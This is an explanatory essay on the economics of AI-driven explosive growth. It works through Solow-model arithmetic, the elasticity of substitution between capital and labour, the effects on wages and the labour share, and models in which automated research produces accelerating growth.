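# Takeoff indicators: how economic data could show AI-driven explosive growth, and why capital replacing labour would cause it

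## Why growth has so far needed more than capital

Capital-driven growth is economic growth that continues through investment alone, with no change in the workforce or technology. Capital means produced goods used to produce other things, such as buildings, machines, computers, software and AI systems. If machines could do workers' jobs well enough, and other machines could build those machines, a country could in principle keep growing just by saving and investing. In *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses "transformation" to mean explosive AI-driven growth in which capital substitutes for labour well enough for capital accumulation alone to drive growth. The lab tracks 12 US statistics that should move if such a change begins, building on tests that the Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015).

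In the textbook model of growth, which Robert Solow set out in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), investment raises income per head for a while and then stops raising it, unless technology improves. Yet the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, after 150 years in which the US rate stayed near 2 per cent. Both views can be right, because AI might change one of the conditions that Solow's result depends on, which we can identify by working through the model with numbers.

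### What one more machine adds

A production function is a formula for how much an economy can produce with given amounts of capital and labour. Write K for capital, L for labour and Y for output, and imagine an economy of 1,000 workers who make a single good. They can consume the good or install it as a machine. Suppose their production function is

$$Y = K^{1/3} L^{2/3}$$

which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form. With 1,000 machines, the 1,000 workers produce 1,000 units a year. With 8,000 machines they produce 2,000, and with 27,000 machines 3,000. So it takes eight times the machines to double output, and twenty-seven times to triple it.

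The marginal product of capital is the extra output from one more machine when the number of workers stays the same. Here it is a third of a unit when there are 1,000 machines, a twelfth when there are 8,000 and a twenty-seventh when there are 27,000. Economists call this decline diminishing returns to capital. It happens even though the later machines are as good as the earlier ones, because the same 1,000 people have to run them all.

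If the workforce grows in proportion to the machines, the decline disappears. Two thousand workers with 16,000 machines produce 4,000 units, twice what 1,000 workers produce with 8,000. A production function has constant returns to scale if doubling every input doubles output. Intuitively, one can always build a second factory next to the first and staff it the same way. Solow stated that this leaves out land and any other resource that nobody can produce more of.

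The same arithmetic shows how income is divided. In a competitive market, the owner of a machine receives its marginal product. With 8,000 machines, that is one twelfth of a unit each, so the owners receive about 667 of the 2,000 units produced. This third of income is the capital share, and the two thirds that go to workers are the labour share. With 27,000 machines, the owners receive 1,000 units out of 3,000, which is again a third, because in the Cobb-Douglas form the return on each machine falls just fast enough to keep the capital share constant. With other production functions, the shares can change as capital accumulates, in a direction that depends on how easily firms can replace workers with machines.

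### Where saving and wear meet

Each year the economy saves a fraction s of its output and installs it as new capital, while a fraction d of the existing capital wears out. The capital stock therefore changes by

$$\Delta K = sY - dK$$

(Solow himself measured output after subtracting wear, and had the workforce grow at a steady rate. The need to equip new workers then does the job that wear does here.) With a saving rate of 20 per cent and depreciation of 5 per cent, the imaginary economy looks like this at four different sizes of its capital stock:

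| Machines | Output | New machines | Machines that wear out | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | +150 |
| 3,375 | 1,500 | 300 | 169 | +131 |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 27,000 | 3,000 | 600 | 1,350 | −750 |

Wear rises in proportion to the number of machines, but saving rises only in proportion to output, which grows more slowly than the number of machines. An economy that starts with 1,000 machines grows by almost 5 per cent in its first year. By the time it has 3,375 machines, its growth has slowed to 1.3 per cent. Growth approaches zero as the economy nears 8,000 machines, where all of its saving goes on replacing machines that wear out. An economy that began with 27,000 machines would shrink towards the same point, which economists call the steady state. There, saving (sY) equals wear (dK), so the ratio of capital to output is s/d, in this case 4.

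Saving more raises the steady state, but growth still stops once the economy reaches it. If people saved 45 per cent of their income, the economy would settle at 27,000 machines and 3,000 units of output. Output would be 50 per cent higher than before, but consumption would rise only from 1,600 units to 1,650. Even if people saved everything, the ratio of capital to output could not go above 20, and output would level off at about 4,470 units, little more than double the original figure. By contrast, US output per person rose nearly seventeenfold between 1870 and 2014, according to *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015).

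### Two per cent a year

Technology has raised output so far, and in the models this technology is labour-augmenting, meaning that it makes each hour of work more productive. If B stands for the productivity of labour, the production function becomes F(K, BL), and a rise in B has the same effect on output as a rise in the number of workers. If B doubles in the imaginary economy, its 1,000 people can do the work of 2,000, the economy can keep 16,000 machines busy instead of 8,000, and output per person rises from 2 units to 4. Investment doubles the capital stock along the way, but only because the better technology stops the return on new machines from falling.

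If B grows by 2 per cent a year, capital and output end up growing by 2 per cent a year too. Saving then has to equip a steadily more capable workforce as well as replace worn-out capital, so the ratio of capital to output settles at s/(d + 0.02), or about 2.9 with the same saving and depreciation rates. The numbers are only illustrative, but Jones puts the actual US ratio, counting homes and public capital, at about 3.

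In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek (2023) attribute inventors' focus on labour to its scarcity. Capital accumulates out of output but labour does not, so over time labour becomes the scarcer input and limits output. Technology that makes labour more productive therefore tends to be more profitable than technology that does the same for machines. On their account, developed countries have improved labour-augmenting technology by about 2 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution.

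Growth accounting gives a rough check on this story. Economists split the growth of output into the parts that measured inputs explain and a remainder, which they call total factor productivity (TFP). The usual split understates technology, since some investment happens only because technology has made it worthwhile. Jones gets round the problem by tracking the ratio of capital to output instead of capital itself. For the production function used here the relation is

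$$\frac{Y}{L} = B\,\sqrt{\frac{K}{Y}}$$

so capital counts as a separate source of growth only if it grows faster than output. In US private business, output per hour grew by 2.5 per cent a year between 1948 and 2013. Jones attributes 2.0 points of that to TFP and 0.3 to changes in the workforce such as longer schooling. The capital–output ratio contributed 0.1.

Output per worker rises only with the square root of the capital–output ratio, so for capital alone to have raised it seventeenfold, the ratio would have had to rise by a factor of 17 squared, or 289. Instead, the ratio has been roughly flat since the middle of the twentieth century. The main weakness of this evidence is that TFP is a residual. It includes everything the statistics miss, and Jones repeats an old description of it as a "measure of our ignorance". The accounting is therefore much better for ruling out capital as the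 main cause of growth than for identifying what the main cause was.

### The Kaldor facts

In the 1950s and early 1960s the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed the regularities that a theory of growth should explain. Jones (2010), in an article with Paul Romer, gives the list: among other things, output per worker and capital per worker both grow at a sustained rate, while the return on capital and the ratio of capital to output stay stable. Trammell and Korinek single out two regularities as the Kaldor facts that matter for AI:

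- output per person grows at a roughly constant rate over the long run;
- labour receives a roughly constant share of output.

An economy with steady labour-augmenting progress has both properties. Machines and effective labour grow at the same rate, so neither becomes scarcer relative to the other, and there is no reason for the division of income between them to change.

The first regularity holds up well in the United States. Jones calculates that output per person grew by an average of 1.76 per cent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 per cent from 1929 to 2007. The Great Depression cut output per person by nearly a fifth in four years, but by 1939 the economy was passing its old peak. This steadiness is recent, though. In Western Europe and the United States combined, living standards only about doubled between the year 1 and 1820. Growth has accelerated over the very long run, which is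 why Trammell and Korinek see no reason to insist that it cannot do so again.

The labour share has been less steady, and can at most be called roughly constant. Using data to 2013, Nordhaus found that capital's share of US income had risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990, and by close to 0.5 a year since 2000. He added that mismeasurement and housing might explain a good part of the rise.

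Neither fact would hold in a takeoff, because capital could replace labour. Adding machines would then no longer make workers the scarce input, so growth could speed up without any improvement in B. A larger share of income would also go to capital. Trammell and Korinek start from a capital share of about 33 per cent today, and in most of the cases they study, the labour share eventually falls towards zero.

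### A higher level, a faster rate, a rising rate

Claims about AI and growth often run together three outcomes that differ enormously after a few decades.

A one-off rise in output raises the level of income but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. The jump from 2,000 to 3,000 units after people began to save more was of this kind. A useful invention has the same effect if it spreads through the economy and its gains are then exhausted. While output is still rising, this can look like a lasting increase in the growth rate. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, point out that automating many jobs within a short period could produce a large but temporary surge in output. An economy that doubled in two years would grow by 41 per cent in each of them, and could be back to 2 per cent growth in the third.

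A permanently faster but constant growth rate requires the return on capital to stop falling before it gets too low. In 1956, Solow worked through an example, an economy in which machines can produce something without any workers. Each extra machine adds less than the one before, but never less than a fixed minimum. If the economy saves enough, and that minimum is high enough, capital and output per head rise "beyond all limits". Diminishing returns therefore stop growth only if returns fall far enough, as they always do in the Cobb-Douglas economy.

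In the extreme case, a machine can do everything a worker does. Let A, the productivity of capital, be the output that one such machine adds in a year, however many others there are. Once machines vastly outnumber people, output is close to AK and capital grows at the rate sA − d. With A equal to 1 and the same saving and depreciation rates as before, that is 15 per cent a year, so the economy doubles about every five years, compared with about every thirty-five years at 2 per cent growth.

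Growth accelerates if A keeps rising. If each machine came to add 2 units a year instead of 1, the same saving rate would give 35 per cent growth, and further improvements would raise growth again. Trammell and Korinek picture robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. Economists call this superexponential growth because it is faster than growth at any constant percentage rate.

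The popular terms do not correspond exactly to these outcomes. "Explosive growth" describes speed. Erdil and Besiroglu use it for growth about ten times faster than is typical of today's richest economies. They define it precisely as a year in which world output exceeds 130 per cent of its previous peak. They measure from the peak so that a quick rebound from a disaster does not count. The figure matches the threshold of 30 per cent a year that the researcher Tom Davidson set in 2021. Growth at a constant rate can meet this definition, growth at a rising rate eventually will, and a one-off surge can meet it for a year or two. Some economists use the phrase more narrowly, for growth whose rate rises without bound.

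Strictly, "singularity" refers to growth whose rate keeps rising. Nordhaus defines it as a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply, as ever faster improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy, and in his model the growth rate has no ceiling. Later usage is looser. *Tracking the economic singularity* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) quotes his definition but then describes the singularity as "a regime of rapid, automation-driven growth", which would include fast growth at a constant rate.

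"Takeoff" is the shift from today's slow, steady growth to explosive growth. The lab used the word for its tracker when it launched in June 2026, but has since replaced it with "transformation". Both terms cover two of the three outcomes: growth at a high constant rate if technology does not advance, and growth at a rising rate as soon as it does.

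## How easily capital must replace labour for growth to sustain itself

Diminishing returns stop growth in the Cobb-Douglas economy, but not in one whose machines can do everything that workers do. Economists use the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, written σ (sigma), to describe economies between these two cases, as well as those where capital replaces labour less easily than in Cobb-Douglas.

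The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the capital–labour ratio firms use when the price of labour relative to capital changes by one per cent. Suppose wages rise by 10 per cent while the cost of renting a machine stays the same. If σ is 0.5, firms respond by using about 5 per cent more capital per worker, and if σ is 2, about 20 per cent more. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where σ is 1, firms use 10 per cent more capital per worker, which offsets the change in prices, so owners and workers keep the same shares of income.

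The same relation, read in the other direction, gives the effect of accumulating capital. If capital per worker rises by 1 per cent, the wage must rise by 1/σ per cent relative to the rental price of a machine before firms will employ all the extra capital. The total income of capital, relative to that of labour, therefore changes by 1 − 1/σ per cent. Economists write ρ (rho) for this number:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma} = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

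Capital and labour are gross substitutes when σ is above 1, which makes ρ positive, and more capital then raises capital's share of income. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and capital and labour are gross complements. The input that accumulates then earns a smaller share of income, and the scarcer input limits output.

### A production function for any elasticity

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function has the same σ at every ratio of capital to labour. In its normalised form it starts from the economy as it is today:

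$$Y = Y_0\left[\pi\left(\frac{AK}{K_0}\right)^{\rho} + (1-\pi)\left(\frac{L}{L_0}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here Y₀, K₀ and L₀ are today's output, capital and labour, and π is today's capital share. A is the productivity of capital relative to its present level, so it equals 1 today. We normalise the formula so that today's capital and labour give today's output and capital share whatever σ is. Changing σ then changes only what happens as the economy moves away from where it is now.

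The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, makes fairly little difference to output at first, but a large difference after the capital stock has doubled many times. With a capital share of 40 per cent, doubling the capital stock with the same workers raises output by 25 per cent if σ is 0.5, by 32 per cent if σ is 1, by 36 per cent if σ is 2, and by 40 per cent if machines and workers are perfect substitutes.

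To find them, hold the workforce at L₀ and divide output by capital:

$$\frac{Y}{K} = \frac{Y_0}{K_0}\left[\pi A^{\rho} + (1-\pi)\left(\frac{K_0}{K}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The second term in the bracket is labour's contribution, and K₀/K shrinks as capital accumulates. If ρ is positive, labour's contribution shrinks to nothing and the first term remains. Output per unit of capital then falls, but only to a floor:

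$$\frac{Y_0}{K_0}\, A\, \pi^{1/\rho}$$

If ρ is negative, labour's term grows without limit. Because the outer exponent 1/ρ is also negative, output per unit of capital falls to zero. The same happens when σ is exactly 1.

When σ equals 1, enough capital could in principle produce any level of output, but higher and higher levels need so much capital that saving cannot maintain it. When σ is below 1, output has an upper limit, however much capital is added. With σ at 0.5 and a capital share of 40 per cent, an economy with infinitely many machines would produce only two thirds more than it does today.

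### Why σ above one is not enough

It is tempting to conclude that growth sustains itself as soon as σ passes 1. But a floor under the productivity of capital helps only if the floor is high enough. The capital stock grows at the rate sY/K − d, that is, saving per unit of capital less depreciation. As Y/K sinks towards its floor, this rate sinks too, and it stays positive for good only if

$$s \cdot \frac{Y_0}{K_0}\, A\, \pi^{1/\rho} > d$$

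If the left side is smaller than d, the economy reaches a steady state on the way down, as in the Cobb-Douglas case. So in this model, σ above 1 is necessary but not sufficient for capital-driven growth.

The table gives the prospects of an economy at five values of σ. In each case the capital share is 40 per cent, capital is worth three years' output, the saving rate is 25 per cent and depreciation is 5 per cent a year. The workforce is fixed, and there is no further progress after the stated change in A.

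| σ | Where output stops if A stays at 1 | A needed for lasting growth | Long-run growth if A rises to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% above today | no value is enough | 0 |
| 1 | 41% above today | no value is enough | 0 |
| 1.5 | 49% above today | 9.4 | 0.3% a year |
| 2 | 54% above today | 3.75 | 8.3% a year |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 80% above today | 1.5 | 28.3% a year |

At today's productivity of capital, all these economies stop growing, even the one where machines are perfect substitutes for workers. In that economy, an extra machine adds 13 per cent of its value to output each year, and people save a quarter of this. Those savings equal 3.3 per cent of the machine's value, less than the 5 per cent it loses to wear each year.

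The third column shows how much more productive capital must become. Under perfect substitution a 1.5-fold rise is enough, but at σ of 1.5 the rise must be more than ninefold. The requirement grows steeply as σ approaches 1, reaching about 59-fold at 1.25 and over 14,000-fold at 1.1. In practice, an economy with σ only just above 1 still has diminishing returns.

These values of A only keep growth from stopping. Growth of 30 per cent a year, Davidson's threshold, requires saving to cover 35 per cent of the capital stock each year instead of 5 per cent, so A must be seven times as large. That is 10.5 under perfect substitution, 26 at σ = 2 and 66 at σ = 1.5.

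### Solow's third example and its successors

None of this is new. The example in which Solow let machines produce something without workers, the last of three in his 1956 article, was a CES function with σ equal to 2:

$$Y = \left(a\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{L}\right)^2$$

Output per unit of capital cannot fall below a² here, so output per worker keeps growing if sa² exceeds n, the growth rate of the workforce, which replaces d in his model. So the idea included the saving condition from the beginning.

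In 1960, the Australian economist John Pitchford extended the analysis to every value of σ, in a paper reprinted in *Economic Growth and Macroeconomic Dynamics* (Dowrick, Pitchford and Turnovsky, 2004). Trevor Swan, who had developed much the same model as Solow in the same year, had concluded that saving could not affect long-run growth. Pitchford showed that this conclusion depended on σ being 1. If substitution is easy and saving is high enough, a further rise in the saving rate makes growth permanently faster. He also saw that economists could not tell from an estimate of σ alone whether an economy met these conditions, because they would also need to know the constant attached to capital in the production function.

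Pitchford showed that when σ is above 1 and the saving condition holds, growth slows towards its long-run rate and never falls below it. In the example, if A jumped to 10 at σ of 2, output would jump immediately and then grow by about 16 per cent a year, slowing towards 8.3 per cent. The ratio of capital to output would rise towards a ceiling. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab expects this ratio to fall eventually, which would require A to keep rising.

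Solow and Pitchford both took the saving rate as given. In 1990 Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli let households decide how much to save. In their model, growth could still continue without technical progress as long as the return on capital stayed far enough above zero to persuade people to keep investing. In models of this kind, the condition for growth depends on how patient households are instead of on a fixed saving rate, s.

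Olivier de La Grandville (2007), in *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow*, points out that Solow's three examples have elasticities of 0, 1 and 2, and bring "increasingly good news" in that order. He turns the saving condition round, so that it gives the lowest σ at which growth can last. In the notation used here, his threshold is

$$\hat\sigma = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\ln \pi}{\ln\left(sAY_0/dK_0\right)}}$$

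For the economy in the table, σ must exceed about 4.2 if capital becomes twice as productive as today, 1.8 if it becomes five times as productive, and 1.5 if it becomes ten times as productive. If capital becomes less than 1.5 times as productive, no value of σ is high enough. Whether takeoff is possible depends on σ, A and the saving rate together.

De La Grandville also treats σ as a kind of efficiency. In the normalised function, a higher σ yields more output from the same inputs whenever their proportions differ from today's. A society could grow richer by becoming better at substituting one input for the other, without any other improvement in technology. He suggests this may explain part of the rapid growth of some Asian economies, but that is much more speculative than the threshold, which follows from the algebra.

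Nordhaus states the same condition for information technology. He asks whether information can replace other inputs, which he calls "stuff", and considers substitution in consumption and production separately. If consumers readily switch to goods that become cheap, such as digital services, overall growth tends towards the growth rate of the digital sector, which may be high but does not rise without bound. For the growth rate to keep rising without bound requires elastic substitution in production, so that firms can replace scarce inputs with rapidly improving ones.

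### One machine, A machines a year

When σ is infinite, the CES function reduces to a sum:

$$Y = AK + BL$$

In this shorter formula, A is again the output that one machine adds in a year. Trammell and Korinek interpret it as the number of machines that a machine can build in that time. In the example above, A starts at 0.13, so a machine takes seven and a half years to produce the equivalent of another. If people reinvest a quarter of output and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year, A has to be above 0.2 for growth to sustain itself, so a machine must produce its own replacement within five years.

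This holds if the stock of capital as a whole can copy itself without any step needing a growing number of people. That stock includes the mines, foundries, chip plants, lorries and the software that runs them, so no individual machine has to copy itself.

The formula also depends on the saving rate, which automation could change. When machines are plentiful, nearly all income goes to their owners, who may not save the same fraction as workers do. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages currently save less than people who live mainly on capital, in which case automation would raise the saving rate and make lasting growth easier. They also cite models in which retired people own most of the capital and spend it, which has the opposite effect. A higher return on capital could also raise or lower saving.

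### When machines replace workers only in making machines

So far one production function has covered everything the economy makes. It is possible, though, that machines will replace workers in factories and data centres well before they replace them in restaurants and nurseries. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with two sectors. In the first, capital makes new capital without any labour, so the capital stock grows at the rate sA − d, where s is now the fraction of capital employed in making more capital. In the second, the remaining capital and all the workers produce consumer goods:

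$$C = \left((1-s)K\right)^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

The second sector is Cobb-Douglas, so workers always receive the fraction 1 − α of its income. Their share of total income, which includes income from the machine-making sector, is lower but also constant. If α is 0.4 and the capital stock grows by 30 per cent a year, consumption and wages both grow by about 11 per cent a year, while the labour share stays the same.

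In this case, growth and the labour share are no longer linked, because diminishing returns apply only to making consumer goods. Each additional machine that makes consumer goods adds less than the last, but this isn't true of machines that make other machines, so the capital stock keeps growing.

Trammell and Korinek set the case aside because it needs an elasticity of exactly 1 in the consumer sector. If σ is higher, the labour share eventually falls to zero, and if it is lower, consumption cannot rise above a ceiling unless labour-augmenting technology improves. This is right about the distant future, but over a few decades the case depends less on σ being exactly 1. Suppose σ in the consumer sector is 0.9, its capital share starts at 40 per cent, and its capital stock increases a hundredfold. Labour's share of the sector's income would rise from 60 to about 71 per cent, and the ceiling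 on consumption would be 99 times today's level. If σ were 1.1, labour's share would fall to about 50 per cent. In either case, an economist who watched only the labour share could miss a very large expansion of capital.

*Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor* (Ray and Mookherjee, 2021) presents a more general model of capital that reproduces itself. Its economy has many consumer goods, and every sector combines machines with tasks that either people or robots can perform. The paper examines when robots can be made without people. In its simplest example, the elasticity of substitution between machines and tasks in the robot industry is only 0.5, which makes them gross complements. Even when machines are very plentiful, one unit of work in this industry yields at most two robots' worth of services. A robot can therefore more than replace itself if, and only if, it does more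 than half of a worker's job.

If a robot can do only half of a worker's job or less, making robots is never profitable. The economy then behaves like Solow's, with no long-run growth, and in this example the labour share stays at 50 per cent. If a robot can do even slightly more than half, the price of robots relative to machines has an upper limit. Income per head then grows without bound, provided that some households are patient enough to keep investing, and the labour share tends towards zero.

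This is consistent with the rule that σ must exceed 1, because the two elasticities measure different things. The σ in the CES function above measures how easily capital of every kind can replace human labour. The elasticity of 0.5 in Ray and Mookherjee's robot industry is between machines and tasks, and robots as well as people can perform those tasks. If we count robots as capital, capital as a whole can replace people completely, even though machines alone are a poor substitute for work. The low elasticities that economists have measured come from a period when nearly all tasks needed a person, so they don't rule out a much higher one later.

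The result itself requires that it be technically possible to automate every task, and that people's spending not shift systematically towards goods that people make better than robots as they grow richer. Workers must also face diminishing returns to training within an occupation. Ray and Mookherjee show how the labour share can stay above zero if any of these conditions fails. Their more basic assumption, which is hard to dispute, is that an investor can buy identical copies of a machine but not of a worker.

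### Robots that are too expensive, for now

The condition on A suggests that takeoff has to wait for better machines. Trammell and Korinek show that it might instead wait for higher wages. Suppose that a robot capable of any job already exists, but costs far more than it is worth. Firms can use a unit of capital either as equipment for workers or as part of a robot. Leaving out general technical progress for the moment, output is

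$$Y = (zK)^{\alpha}\left(L + \theta(1-z)K\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

where z is the fraction of capital used as equipment and θ is the number of workers that one unit of capital replaces when it takes the form of a robot. A robot that does one person's work therefore costs 1/θ.

While capital is scarce, firms build no robots and z is 1. This is an ordinary Cobb-Douglas economy, and anyone who measured σ would find that it was 1. As technology improves, the economy accumulates equipment, each worker has more of it, and wages rise. The price of a robot stays the same. Robots become worth building once

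$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{1}{\theta}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

With α at 0.4, this happens when capital per worker exceeds two thirds of the price of a robot. Suppose a robot costs $3 million and capital per worker is now $500,000. Capital per worker would have to reach $2 million, which would take about 70 years at 2 per cent growth a year.

From then on, firms divide new capital between equipment and robots so that both earn the same return, and output becomes a weighted sum of K and L. Capital and labour are now perfect substitutes at the margin, although the available technology has not changed. The elasticity of substitution, σ, depends on how much capital this economy has, whereas in a CES function it is constant by assumption. An estimate of σ from the years before the switch would be accurate for those years but could not be used to predict the switch.

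Capital may not be able to sustain growth by itself at that moment, because the saving condition still applies. Before the switch, with growth of 2 per cent and depreciation of 5, the economy invests 7 per cent of its capital stock each year. New capital earns only 40 per cent of the average output per unit of capital, so saving from the output it adds comes to 2.8 per cent of the capital stock, less than the 5 per cent lost to depreciation. The return on capital has to rise by almost 80 per cent before accumulation can continue on its own. If general productivity keeps growing at the pace that produced the 2 per cent growth, this takes nearly another half century. The change would be gradual and would depend mostly on ordinary technical progress for decades.

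From this model, Trammell and Korinek conclude that a period of rapid growth and a falling labour share will probably come at some point, whether or not economic data suggest that it is close. Falling robot prices would make it come sooner, but rising wages are enough to cause it eventually. This argument depends on the assumption that robots do not become more expensive as wages rise. In Ray and Mookherjee's example, where robots do less than half of a worker's job, they do become more expensive because making them requires human work that costs more each year. The switch to robots therefore never happens. The conclusion thus depends on whether robots can be produced without human work, and the current price of a robot is not evidence of whether they can.

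### Higher wages and a vanishing labour share

A labour share that falls to zero sounds like poverty for workers, but the share is a fraction of a total that is growing. In the CES function with a fixed workforce, the wage is proportional to output raised to the power 1/σ. Suppose capital accumulation multiplies output by 100, starting from a labour share of 60 per cent:

| σ | Wage, as a multiple of today's | Labour share |
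|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 22 | 13% |
| 2 | 10 | 6% |
| infinite | 1 | 0.6% |

When σ is 2, wages rise to ten times today's level as workers' share of income falls by nine tenths. Wages rise because labour is still a slightly different input from capital, so it becomes more valuable as capital becomes plentiful. Wages stay where they were only if capital is a perfect substitute for labour.

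Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If newcomers have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, existing workers as a group gain from specialising, though workers in the jobs the newcomers do best may lose.

Ray and Mookherjee reach a similar conclusion for an economy with many occupations. All wages rise without limit if workers can move, at a limited cost, into occupations, or a succession of them, where a person's value relative to a robot's keeps growing as people become scarcer. If a robot's efficiency relative to a person's stays above some minimum in every occupation, wages have an upper limit even though income per head does not.

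Wages can also fall. The calculation in the table assumes that labour productivity does not change, but better robots can reduce it by drawing capital away from workers. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with an economy in which robots produce goods alone in one sector, while people with equipment produce them in another. When robots improve, investors move capital from workers' equipment into robots until the returns are equal again, so each worker has less equipment and produces less. With α at 0.4, wages in this economy rise only if labour-augmenting technology improves at more than two thirds of the rate at which robots do. In the economy where firms adopt robots only once wages are high enough, wages fall after adoption if robots improve by more than 3 per cent a year while general productivity grows by 1.2 per cent.

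Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages somewhat worse. If land and other resources that nobody can produce receive a constant 5 per cent of income, and all technical progress goes into capital, Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that wages rise only when σ is below 20. Above 20, machines are such close substitutes for workers that the two compete for the same limited land, and each additional machine lowers wages.

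## What turns fast growth into accelerating growth

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses "transformation" for both fast growth at a constant rate and growth at a rising rate, but the two soon lead to very different economies. Which one happens depends on whether machines keep getting more productive.

We can compare two copies of the economy in which machines do all the work, both with an initial output of 100, a saving rate of 20 per cent and depreciation of 5 per cent. In one, A stays at 1, and in the other it starts at 1 and grows by 5 per cent a year.

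| Year | Output, A fixed | Growth that year | Output, A rising | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 15% | 121 | 20.8% |
| 2 | 132 | 15% | 147 | 21.8% |
| 3 | 152 | 15% | 181 | 22.9% |
| 4 | 175 | 15% | 224 | 24.1% |
| 5 | 201 | 15% | 281 | 25.3% |
| 10 | 405 | 15% | 1,017 | 32.3% |
| 20 | 1,637 | 15% | 35,494 | 52.8% |

When A rises, better machines add 5 per cent to output directly. They also leave more output to invest, so the number of machines grows faster each year. This growth is double-exponential because the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

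The assumption that A stays fixed is more a benchmark than a forecast. Trammell and Korinek point out that inventors' incentive to focus on making labour more productive reverses once machines can replace workers. Capital then does nearly all of the production, so improving it is usually the best use of a research budget.

### When machines do the research

Better machines come from research, and AI could take over research before it takes over most other work. Economists describe research with an idea production function, which relates the growth rate of technology to the effort that goes into it. The usual form goes back to an article that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A now stand for technology in general, R for research effort and c for a constant:

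$$g_A = c\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster technology grows when more researchers work at the same time. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as technology advances.

For technology to grow at a steady rate, research effort has to rise just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, which gives

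$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_R$$

where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. For the US economy, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that λ/β is about one third. Research effort therefore has to grow by 3 per cent a year to keep technology growing by 1 per cent.

If machines do the research, the economy can buy more research effort with its own output. Suppose first that production still needs workers, whose number is fixed, so output rises only in line with technology. Each doubling of technology then doubles the resources available for research, and growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, every doubling of technology raises its growth rate by about 15 per cent. With λ still at 0.6 and β at 1.8, which matches Bloom's ratio, every doubling cuts the growth rate by more than half.

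Capital accumulation makes the condition easier to meet, because better technology raises output, and some of that output becomes new machines. If output is proportional to AK^α, where α is capital's share of income, growth accelerates when

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} + \alpha > 1$$

Using Bloom's estimate, α must exceed about two thirds for growth to accelerate, roughly double capital's share today. Erdil and Besiroglu find the same threshold, 0.68, and consider it strong support for explosive growth, because AI that replaced most workers would push α well above it. Automating research alone would leave α at about a third, below the threshold.

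When the condition holds, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that each doubling of output takes less time than the one before, and output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. Well before that date, a real economy would run short of something the model leaves out.

One third might be the wrong value of λ/β for AI, however. Trammell and Korinek collect several reasons to expect a higher one:

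- As research has expanded, the average ability of researchers has probably fallen. Correcting for this raises the estimate to about three fifths, and a lab that can copy its best AI researcher would not face the problem.
- In semiconductors, efficiency has improved about five times as fast as the research workforce has grown, which suggests a ratio of 5 if other industries' discoveries did not contribute.
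- In AI software, the ratio appears to be above 1, because the computing needed for a given capability has roughly halved each year while the number of researchers has grown a little more slowly.

These figures are uncertain. Bloom's method identifies only the ratio of λ to β, so both could be large or both close to zero. If both are close to zero, extra researchers hardly speed up progress, perhaps because each experiment has to wait for the last. Growth would then have a limit that no number of AI researchers could raise. Research may also need information that only a working economy produces, such as records of what people learn in their jobs. Even brilliant AI researchers would then have to wait for the rest of the economy to produce it.

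Acceleration also faces a commercial obstacle, because an inventor profits from a new process only until somebody finds a better one. Faster innovation shortens that period, so investors may put less money into research even when the technology would allow more.

Even if automated research cannot sustain acceleration, it could cause a burst of progress. Trammell and Korinek estimate that AI software as capable and efficient as the brain could run about 10 million virtual researchers on the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the total computing power of Nvidia chips has been doubling about every ten months. The burst might last long enough to produce machines that can do everything else.

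### Several loops at once

A single equation for research leaves out how progress in one field helps another. Faster chips speed up software research, better software helps to design chips, and both raise the economic output that pays for further research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model such a network of sectors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and find that growth accelerates if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

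Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate growth on their own can do so together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 1 per cent better software raises the yearly improvement in software by 0.8 per cent and in chips by 0.3 per cent, and that 1 per cent better chips raise the yearly improvement in chips by 0.8 per cent and in software by 0.3 per cent. If only one of the two improves, its growth fades, because each 1 per cent gain raises its next yearly improvement by less than 1 per cent. But if both get 1 per cent better, the yearly improvement in each rises by 1.1 per cent, and growth accelerates.

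In general, all such effects go in a square table, with a row and a column for each thing that accumulates. Growth accelerates if the table's largest eigenvalue, here 1.1, is above 1. For an economy with one technology and one kind of capital, the rule reduces to λ/β + α > 1.

In a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough. The six-year figure is only as reliable as the assumption that the recent trends continue.

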